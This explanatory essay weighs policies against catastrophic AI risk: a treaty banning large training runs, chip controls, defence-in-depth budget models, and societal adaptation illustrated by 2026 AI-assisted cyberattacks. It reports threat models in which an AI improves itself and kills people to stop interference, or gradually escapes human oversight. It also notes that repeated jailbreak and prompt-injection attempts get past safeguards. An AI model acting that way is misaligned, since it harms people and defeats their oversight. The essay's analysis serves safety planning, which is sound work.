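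The book's website sets out possible terms in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, have developed a similar agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition. The main provisions are:

- Governments would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times as many.
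- Developers would need approval for runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and inspectors could monitor them.
- Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

People could keep using existing models, and the draft treaty allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would take four years to perform 10^24 operations, so a developer could not easily carry out a prohibited run on an unmonitored cluster. The same chips would need only about two weeks to perform 10^22 operations.

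Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model because nobody can reliably predict how much computation it would take to produce one. Delay would also let more chips spread and give states time to build secret facilities. They doubt defences would be an adequate substitute, since AI may make some attacks cheap and almost impossible to stop. They would keep the ban until superintelligence can be made safe, which they think could take decades.

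Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues expect this to require more invasive inspections, which they hope to avoid by concentrating on training. The Axios report suggests that it may already be too late for that. If companies already have models they struggle to contain, a ban on new training runs would leave those models in use.

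The other difficulty is getting every country to comply. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that leaders who understood the danger would want to join, out of fear for their own lives, and would use military force if necessary against a country that went ahead anyway. But they accept that a reckless government might take the risk if it expected a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

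This is awkward for the proposal, because Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. They believe this should be enough to persuade governments to agree to a ban. It may be, but 10% is much closer to the odds at which Yudkowsky and Soares think a state might gamble than to the near-certainty they think would remove the temptation.

Nuclear weapons provide a partly encouraging precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. The world has survived those four failures, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would not survive a single failure to prevent someone from building superintelligence.

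### Smuggled chips and cheaper training

Existing chip controls leak. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Two weeks earlier, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) had reported purchases by universities that the controls were supposed to exclude.

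A ban on superintelligence leaves much less room for chip smuggling than a policy meant only to slow a rival down. A thousand smuggled H100s, running at half speed, could perform the prohibited 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total.

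Controls may also encourage other countries to make their own chips. Jordan Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese makers' share reached 41%. China had reasons to build this industry anyway, so the controls cannot be the only cause of the change. Still, the bottleneck will be less useful to the United States if Chinese developers can buy the chips they need at home.

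Progress in algorithms is a deeper problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 operations would achieve what now takes 10^24. A dangerous run could then fall below the threshold for approval, and sixteen chips could complete it in two weeks. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

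Distillation further reduces the cost of building capable models. A developer who trains a small model on a large model's answers can give it some of the large model's ability without repeating the original training. Controls on large training runs would not cover this if the large model already existed.

For these reasons, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips, although they think such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Limits on research would be much harder to enforce than limits on data centres. Inspectors can look for a building that uses a lot of electricity, but a researcher may need only a few colleagues and a small computer to find a better algorithm.

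Controls in one country would also delay the spread of capabilities only briefly. *Deep Ignorance* put the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones at six to twelve months in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that countries gain no lasting advantage by abandoning safety rules. But if capabilities spread that quickly, one country's restrictions won't hold them back for long either, though defenders could use the extra months.

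### Mistakes at the gate

A regulator that stops dangerous models will also stop some harmless ones. Suppose developers propose 1,000 training runs, of which 50 are dangerous, and the regulator blocks 90% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the others. It would block 45 dangerous runs and 95 harmless ones. This might be worthwhile if any of the dangerous runs could cause a catastrophe, but the lost benefits could include medical research and better defences.

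Pachocki, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), calls the need to defend against other AI systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness. Willison argues that unequal access to strong models is already making it harder for people to secure their software.

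More selective controls could reduce this drawback. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company could filter sensitive biology out of a closed model and then give trusted users access to a separate database containing it. A vaccine researcher, for example, could consult the database through the model. But this works only for knowledge the company can separate from the rest. A ban on large training runs is much less selective.

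Errors in the other direction accumulate as developers propose more models. The earlier calculation covered one dangerous model. If developers submit ten for approval and the gate has an independent 10% chance of failing on each, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%. Even with the twenty defences behind the gate, the chance of catastrophe is about 48%. A gate that is strong enough for one decision may therefore be too weak for a long series of them, unless regulators learn from near misses and improve it.

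Some harmful models will also pass inspection for good reasons. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites reports of people who were harmed mentally or physically while using chatbots, and notes that long conversations can weaken a model's safety training. An inspector might judge such a model's capabilities correctly and still miss what would happen when people used it.

Controls at the source also depend on who runs them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticises current rules for leaving developers largely in charge of assessing their own risks. Companies lack independence, and their routines can filter out information about risk that a regulator needs. Public control would help, but a public agency can be slow or give in to pressure. Under the draft treaty, a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would go ahead by default if the international agency did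 not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend the deadline, but if overworked it might fail to do so.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse a system that concentrates chips in a few places, monitors training runs and tracks researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company might build a superintelligence it could control, leaving perhaps one to ten people in charge of the world's most powerful technology. This answer is reasonable if superintelligence is close and controllable, but if it is distant, the surveillance would begin long before the danger meant to justify it.

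## The case for several layers of defence

Even a well-run gate will sometimes let a dangerous model through, so people who favour defence in depth ask what would then stop the harm. A simple probability model shows when several layers work better than a single strong one.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, start from the observation that harmful events are common but very few of them could wipe out humanity. They explain this by three layers of defence, all of which an event must get past to cause extinction:

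- Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe happens at all.
- Response makes it less likely that a catastrophe grows into a global one, on a scale that might threaten civilisation.
- Resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

"Resilience" has a narrower meaning here than in most writing about AI, where it covers recovery from harm on any scale.

Suppose terrorists engineer a virus. Prevention fails if nobody uncovers the plot before they release it. Response fails if the virus spreads faster than health services can contain it. Resilience then fails only if the virus reaches even submarine crews and isolated communities, or leaves the survivors unable to rebuild.

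These layers do not correspond to upstream and downstream controls. DNA screening, for example, is a downstream control but counts as prevention here, because it can stop the attack from happening.

### Why halving matters

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk as

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe; *g* is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has happened; and *e* is the probability that humanity dies out, given a global catastrophe.

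The formula holds even if the layers share weaknesses, because *g* and *e* are conditional. Multiplying the layers' normal failure rates together is a mistake, since whatever defeated the first layer may also have weakened the next.

If *c* is 20%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 10%, the probability of extinction is 1%. Reducing *c* by ten percentage points lowers this to 0.5%, while reducing *g* by ten points lowers it only to 0.8%. Halving any one of the three halves the probability of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise people to compare how many times they could halve each factor, rather than how many percentage points they could remove.

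A probability close to 100% is often hard to halve. For example, if a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, and there may be little anyone can do at that stage to prevent this. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend nothing on a futile response and put the money into finding and deflecting asteroids and securing food for survivors.

### Dividing a budget

The formula does not specify how much a layer improves with spending. One plausible assumption is that spending *x* on a layer divides its failure rate by 1 + *x*. The first unit of money then halves the rate, the next halving costs two more units, and the one after that costs another four.

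A government with a budget of 6 divides the total risk by 7 if it spends everything on one layer. If it spends 2 on each of the three layers, it divides the risk by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. A 1% risk of extinction falls to 0.14% in the first case and to 0.04% in the second.

This advantage comes entirely from diminishing returns, meaning that a layer becomes harder to improve as it gets better. If every unit of money halved a layer's failure rate, however much people had already spent on it, the budget would divide the risk by 64 whether they spent it on one layer or spread it across several. Diminishing returns are likely for most safety measures, because people tend to make the cheapest improvements first.

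Spreading money evenly across all layers is a mistake when one of them cannot be improved. If response cannot help, as with the asteroid, splitting the money evenly between the other two layers divides the risk by 4 × 4, or 16. Splitting it evenly across all three divides the risk by only 9.

Set-up costs can reverse the result. An inspectorate needs staff, legal powers and equipment before it catches anyone. Suppose each layer costs 2 to set up, and only spending beyond that reduces its failure rate. The table shows how many times smaller the risk becomes when the rest of the budget is divided equally between the layers.

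| Budget | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 11 | 25 | 27 |

With a budget of 6, the best choice is to spend everything on one layer, and a government that set up all three would have nothing left to make any of them work. Two layers become the best choice at a budget of about 7, and three at about 11.5.

These figures are evidence against a common claim in cybersecurity. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the theory that several different, independent controls reduce risk more than perfecting any single one, because an attacker has to evade them all. This is sound advice for an organisation that can afford to run several controls properly, but one with a small budget may be safer with a single working control than with three that are written into policy but barely implemented.

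Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise expect defence in depth to be best if, and only if, the total budget is relatively large, because one layer may offer much cheaper improvements at first. Suppose there are no set-up costs and money goes four times as far in prevention, so that spending *x* divides the failure rate by 1 + 4*x* there and by 1 + *x* in each of the other two layers. The first 0.75 units of spending should then all go to prevention, and the three layers should share any further spending equally.

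The condition applies to everyone's spending combined. A small foundation need not divide its grants among three layers if governments already pay for two of them. It does more good by supporting whichever layer other funders have neglected.

For AI, the underfunded layers of defence may be those outside the companies. Bengio and colleagues report that private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024, while most of the commitments they list for societal resilience amount to tens of millions of dollars or less. The large exception is a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, which covers resilience among other causes. The AI industry as a whole can clearly afford several layers, so a shortage of money is a poor reason to rely on one.

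### Which stage comes first?

Early and late stages count equally in the formula. Halving the chance that a catastrophe begins reduces the risk of extinction exactly as much as halving the chance that it kills the last survivors.

This neutrality disappears once people also care about disasters that humanity survives. With the same starting figures as before, the three options have very different effects on the smaller disasters:

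| Change | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Halve *c* (prevention) | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Halve *g* (response) | 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Halve *e* (resilience) | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |

Better prevention makes all three outcomes less likely, while better resilience affects only the chance of extinction. If both require the same resources, prevention is therefore the better choice for anyone who counts the deaths in a global catastrophe as a serious loss in themselves. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise call avoiding catastrophe altogether the most desirable outcome.

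Safety engineers often rank protections by how close they are to the source of the danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) applies this approach, which it traces to nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, to AI. It lists protections in descending order of effectiveness, from training data through the model and the surrounding system to the wider world. In the budget example, this ranking implies that money achieves more when spent closer to the source. The results on data filtering support that claim when the danger comes from a well-defined body of knowledge, but not when it comes from a model's general ability.

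The nature of the catastrophe matters too. In the AI example that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss, a machine-learning system improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They call the catastrophe's origin "unseen" because the developers do not know that their work could have this result. The catastrophe grows by "leverage", meaning a few large jumps, which leaves few chances to respond. At the last stage, the danger is an agent that wants nobody to survive and could anticipate the survivors' plans.

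If response and resilience are nearly hopeless against such a system, the budget should go to prevention. Spending all 6 units there divides the risk by 7, while splitting them evenly across the three stages divides it by only 3. The case for a global ban on superintelligence rests on similar reasoning.

However, the example does not prove that response is hopeless. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that the danger might instead grow in a rapid series of smaller steps. Even if it grows in a few jumps, blocking one of them could achieve a lot. For instance, if a system needed many more chips before it could do serious harm, it would be worth developing a way to cut off its access to them.

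An engineered pandemic grows through many infections, and people have a chance to interrupt each one. If cases double every three days, a response that starts twelve days earlier has one-sixteenth as many cases to deal with. Someone who mainly fears the misuse of AI in biology therefore has more reason to spread money across the stages than someone who mainly fears an AI takeover.

Prevention can have layers of its own. Before a model causes any harm, its developers can filter the training data, a regulator can refuse to approve the training run, and staff can monitor how the model behaves in internal use. If these three measures fail independently, splitting the 6 units evenly among them again divides the risk by 27. Someone who believes nobody could stop an escaped superintelligence still has good reason to want more than one barrier before it escapes.

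### Late layers need an early start

A layer protects nobody until it is ready. Suppose a government divides its 6 units equally among prevention, response and resilience, but the last two take ten years to build and the catastrophe begins after five. Only prevention is ready in time, so the spending divides the risk by 3 instead of 27. Putting all 6 units into prevention would have divided the risk by 7.

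Many measures that act late in the chain must therefore begin early. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about recovery from an AI-caused disaster, which people have to prepare for before the disruption starts. Preparation includes deciding which essential functions to preserve and how to restore the rest. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also want governments to keep their response teams constantly ready, with plans they can carry out quickly. Those plans must remain usable during the emergency, so instructions for a power cut should not exist only on a computer.

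A response layer that takes ten years to build will arrive too late if work on it starts only after controls at the source have failed. This weakens one argument for concentrating on the source, which is that response can be left until later. Deciding between early and late layers therefore often means deciding what to start this year.

Sequencing also matters within a layered plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework from the technology company G42 that sets a level of protection against misuse and a level of security for each dangerous capability. G42 requires both to be in place before a model reaches the capability threshold. If the model reaches the threshold first, G42 has broken its own rule, even if it adds the protections later.

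Some early spending strengthens every layer at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that even regional wars can weaken many defences by making it harder for governments to cooperate. If better cooperation lowered each of *c*, *g* and *e* by a fifth, the risk of extinction would fall by almost half, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether work on such underlying conditions is a better use of money than work on particular risks.

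### How AI developers and official reports use the idea

Official reports on AI safety adopted defence in depth early. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) advised against relying on any single line of defence, because general-purpose models change quickly and their inner workings are hard to understand. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called the approach "helpful" and extended it beyond the model to equipment and reagents an attacker would need.

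In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe how developers increasingly combine models trained to refuse harmful requests with input and output filters and further monitoring. Bengio and colleagues also treat society's ability to absorb harm as a layer of defence for when the technical layers fail.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among the company's core principles and describes it as borrowed from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. Some of OpenAI's layers come from training, which teaches models safety values, how to handle conflicting instructions, and how to resist hostile inputs. Others lie outside the model, such as information security and monitoring after release. In 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after a series of incidents, then rebuilt its safeguards around defence in depth and monitoring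 whole sequences of actions.

Google DeepMind also invokes defence in depth against misuse, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. That paper contrasts defence in depth with a "unitary model", in which researchers look for one extremely dependable technique, and favours layers because no known technique is dependable enough. In its illustration, the chance that every layer fails at once is one in ten billion, which ten layers would achieve if each failed a tenth of the time and the failures were independent.

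AI systems that act for themselves can be safeguarded at more points than those that don't. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards at successive stages of an agent's work. Developers can screen the information it receives, check its plan against fixed constraints, limit the tools it can use, and look for anomalies when it reviews the results. They can also log each step for later inspection. The paper notes that safeguards may make an agent more expensive or less useful, so each added layer has drawbacks that continue after the initial work of setting it up.

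Developers are much better at listing layers of defence than at measuring how effective they are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It proposes estimating the share of attacks that each layer misses, multiplying the shares, and correcting the result where the layers are not independent.

Safeguards that stop most attacks can still fail when attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose a set of safeguards stops all but one attack in a thousand. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, someone who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of getting through. Bengio and colleagues report that one initiative collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads succeed less often than they used to, but their success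 rate is still fairly high within ten attempts. A rule that suspends users after several suspicious requests may add more protection than another filter because it limits the number of attempts.

### What reactors and computer networks can teach

Nuclear engineers have done the most to measure their layers of defence. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes that some regulators require reactor operators to estimate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a set limit. AI developers do not usually have to do this. Software failure rates are hard to estimate, so developers can use the budget model to compare plans but should not trust a figure like one in ten billion.

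A nuclear weapons accident shows the value of having more than one safeguard. Ee and colleagues describe how a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, so a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. The extra layers saved many lives, but one accident had removed three of the four, far more than anyone would expect if they failed independently.

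Reactor designers try to avoid this by making their layers different from one another as well as separate. For example, they may buy pumps from two manufacturers in case one design has a hidden fault. AI developers can do the same by using monitors with different training or by adding human reviewers. Duplicating a program helps less than duplicating a machine, because a second pump can take over when the first wears out, while a second copy of a faulty program has the same fault.

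Ee and colleagues consider cybersecurity a closer model for AI than nuclear safety, because it also deals with fast-changing systems and with opponents who search for weak points. Reactor designers plan for hazards such as earthquakes, which don't adapt to the defences against them. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers linked to Russia hid their code in a trusted supplier's software updates, which got past standard defences and infected 18,000 companies. Because of such opponents, cybersecurity experts have stopped relying on any one fixed set of layers.

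Ee and colleagues recommend three ways for AI developers to look for gaps in their defences. Developers can list the safety functions an organisation must perform, examine each phase of a model's life, or catalogue the methods attackers use. Each approach reveals gaps the others miss. For instance, a catalogue of known attacks offers little help against a new one, while strong access controls may still work. When Ee and colleagues applied the first two methods to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023, they found weak provision for monitoring and incident response after release, and no adequate system for tying release decisions to the results of risk assessments.

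Cybersecurity is a less reliable guide to the worst dangers. Most companies can survive a breach, restore their files from a backup and repair the weakness, so they can learn which layers work by watching some of them fail. For the most dangerous AI systems, Ee and colleagues suggest the stricter methods that governments use to protect national security, such as physically disconnecting computers from outside networks. This isolation is expensive and limits the use of systems whose commercial value depends on being connected.

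## The case for defending society rather than restricting models

An AI company can cut its own model off from the internet, but it can't do the same to models that other people build a few months later. Some researchers therefore expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever the leading developers do. They want much more effort to go into defending the places an attack would hit, such as hospitals, power grids and companies that sell DNA.

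*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) begins its argument with the falling cost of training models. The computing for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later another company, Mosaic, offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The paper also cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computation than GPT-3. As costs fall, a government that wanted to control everyone able to reach a given level of capability would have to oversee ever smaller organisations, and eventually perhaps individuals.

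Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation as a complement to controls on models. Adaptation reduces the harm that AI capabilities do, given which ones exist and how far they have spread. Governments similarly respond to climate change by both cutting emissions and building flood defences.

Road safety is a precedent for societal adaptation. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* recounts that road deaths rose with the number of vehicles for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving all helped. The example suggests that societies can adapt, but also that they may do so slowly, since cars had been killing people for decades before deaths began to fall.

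### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on models act on development and spread. Adaptation acts on the other three steps. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write personalised emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords:

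- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can prosecute offenders.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Staff can learn to recognise such emails, and the company can require a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage once the criminal is inside. If the company has planted false documents among the real ones, a foreign buyer cannot trust what the criminal sells.

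They apply the same scheme to an unintended loss of control, in which institutions hand decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better than people. Eventually, AI systems replace some board members, policymakers and military commanders. As the work becomes harder for people to check, the institutions hand over the auditing too. The initial harm is that AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. Later effects could include the escalation of a war or, if the systems' aims conflict with human interests, an existential catastrophe.

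To avoid harm, governments could keep AI out of certain decisions until it has passed trials like those for new medicines. As a defence, they could protect employees who report problems and require human approval for some decisions, as a US bill proposed in 2023 for the launch of nuclear weapons. As a remedy, they could give an agency the power to remove harmful AI systems from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies intervene against companies.

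These measures are sensible against a gradual handover of power, but the remedy works only while officials can still remove the system. Bernardi and colleagues also count research into making AI act as people want among the defences. Such research fits poorly with their definition of adaptation, because it changes the model instead of the society around it.

A society adapts by repeatedly identifying and assessing risks, choosing responses, implementing them and measuring whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. The cycle depends partly on information such as reports of large training runs and the results of pre-release tests, so even an adaptation strategy needs some oversight of developers. The cycle can also stall after people understand the problem. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known.

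### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for relying more heavily on downstream defences. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades because people and organisations change slowly.

Proponents of societal defences argue that a model's own safeguards cannot be the main protection against misuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model does not have. An attacker might ask for a summary of someone's social media posts and then for a persuasive email. Marketing staff make the same requests, and only the attacker's own software combines the answers into a fraud. Refusing these requests would obstruct honest users. Email filters and browser warnings avoid this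 problem because they act where the fraud reaches its target.

The argument is strong for phishing but weaker for requests that few innocent people make. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments removed dangerous biology knowledge from a model without any visible loss of unrelated abilities, which would be impossible if every dangerous capability were as ordinary as writing emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that, as costs fall, governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the limits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military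 confrontation. Governments could partly enforce it because bomb-makers need enriched uranium, and inspectors can look for that.

Restrictions could also make society more fragile. If most software relied on a few permitted models, a flaw in one could expose many users at once, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A government that counted on containing a capability might have no defences ready when someone leaked the weights. Defenders could lose useful tools as well. Google, for example, has used language models to find flaws in open-source software.

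Narayanan and Kapoor think most resilience policies would be useful no matter how AI develops. These include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, and building early warning systems. But they acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as promoting open model releases, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. This offers little protection for open releases, because nobody can reverse them.

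Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop the position further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the human and organisational obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives accept the power but dismiss the obstacles, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing improvements in capability. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the obstacles seriously.

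They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They consider alignment only one part of a broad portfolio of defences, and resilience its "most neglected component". The 2025 essay argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions, but the 2026 article predicts that adaptation will require "dramatic institutional change".

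The time available for such change depends partly on whether AI can automate AI research, which would probably shorten it. Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test this with long, open-ended research tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) explains how much time defenders might have. The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any particular level of performance falls rapidly once someone has reached it. Policies can therefore target either the frontier, meaning whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, or a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox.

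Export controls on chips can reduce the number of organisations able to train frontier models, which may need hundreds of thousands of chips. But they cannot keep a fixed level of capability rare for long, because a task that once required a world-class cluster can often be done a couple of years later on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. If nuclear weapons had developed this way, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb would have kept falling until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. A terrorist needs only that fixed level, so Toner considers indefinite nonproliferation both ineffective and dangerous to freedom.

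The alternative is to use the "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, governments could help infrastructure operators improve their security and get the latest AI into defensive software before attackers have it. They could also guard against pandemics by screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens.

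Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases for a limited time, or researchers can forecast a dangerous capability earlier, for instance by testing how much a model helps novices with biology. The strategy therefore includes some upstream control. Toner also finds that many advocates of nonproliferation want a delay of only a year or two, which is much closer to this proposal than their public arguments suggest.

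### How long the buffer lasts

The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones gives a rough measure of the buffer. On general capability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and the best American one 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on cybersecurity alone, so its figure is the most relevant to cyberattacks.

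The gap between open and closed models may also be shrinking. Mozilla estimates that the length of task a model can handle doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Closed models can currently handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though the trends may well change before then.

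The true buffer could be longer than the lag if companies warn defenders about a model before releasing it, or shorter if criminals can get illicit access to a closed model instead of waiting for an open one.

Whether six months is enough depends on how quickly organisations adopt defences. Suppose they adopt a new defence at a steady rate, taking *T* months on average. After a buffer of *B* months, the share still unprotected is e^(−*B*/*T*).

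| Buffer | Unprotected if adoption takes 3 months on average | Unprotected if it takes 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 26% | 72% |
| 6.5 months | 11% | 58% |
| 12 months | 2% | 37% |

The share of organisations protected depends only on the ratio of the buffer, *B*, to the average time they take to act, *T*, so doubling the buffer protects as many as halving that time. At the present lag in cybersecurity, a defence that takes organisations a year on average to put in place would leave most of them exposed when the capability becomes widely available. Even 2% left exposed may be too many if attackers can do serious damage through any one of them.

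### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Recent events provide a partial test. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyberattack and defence within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of late September, nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

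By 24 November this had changed. In a post called *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software that lets AI agents find and exploit weaknesses, much of it made for testing an organisation's own defences. They combined it with cheap open models or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission.

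In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports the NCSC's assessment that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than those by people working without AI tools, but that none of the weaknesses were new. An AI agent could take minutes to find a forgotten password or access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

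This supports the claim that known defences work against attackers who use AI. It is much less encouraging about whether people will adopt those defences in time. Organisations had about three months between the Five Eyes warning and the start of the rise, but they had known how to fix this kind of weakness for much longer. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment in resilience.

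The episode supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. Incident reports leave out many attacks that good security stopped, so they cannot show what share of organisations was prepared. The NCSC may also be seeing the easiest cases. It described the new tools as noisy, which makes them easy to detect, and warned that future ones might be stealthier. Undetected attacks could be harder to prevent than those it assessed.

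Defenders did make progress over the same period. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, an operating system that many servers use, had patched more than a thousand in a month. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and many of the organisations that depend on this software did not adapt as quickly as its makers.

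### Slow and underfunded

Some organisations are creating new weaknesses while the old ones remain. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

Funding for resilience has begun to arrive, notably through the OpenAI Foundation's pledge, and public interest is growing. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, notes that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. More money will help develop better tools, but a hospital still has to install them and accept some disruption in the process. An organisation with weak security also bears only part of the damage when attackers use its systems to reach others, so governments have good reason to require basic precautions rather than just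 recommend them.

Supporters of adaptation can reply that their strategy does not have to wait for a treaty. A ban on large training runs may fail if one major country refuses to join, but a state government or water company can improve its own defences whatever other countries do. Toner sees the number of people who can contribute as a reason for optimism, although relying on so many people to act also makes progress uneven.

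### When the attacker has the advantage

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems and fix flaws first. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers will gain more, at least in the short term. Automated tools do well when success is easy to check, as it is in an attack, where the malicious software either works or doesn't. Defence often has no such clear measure. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to approve each risky step.

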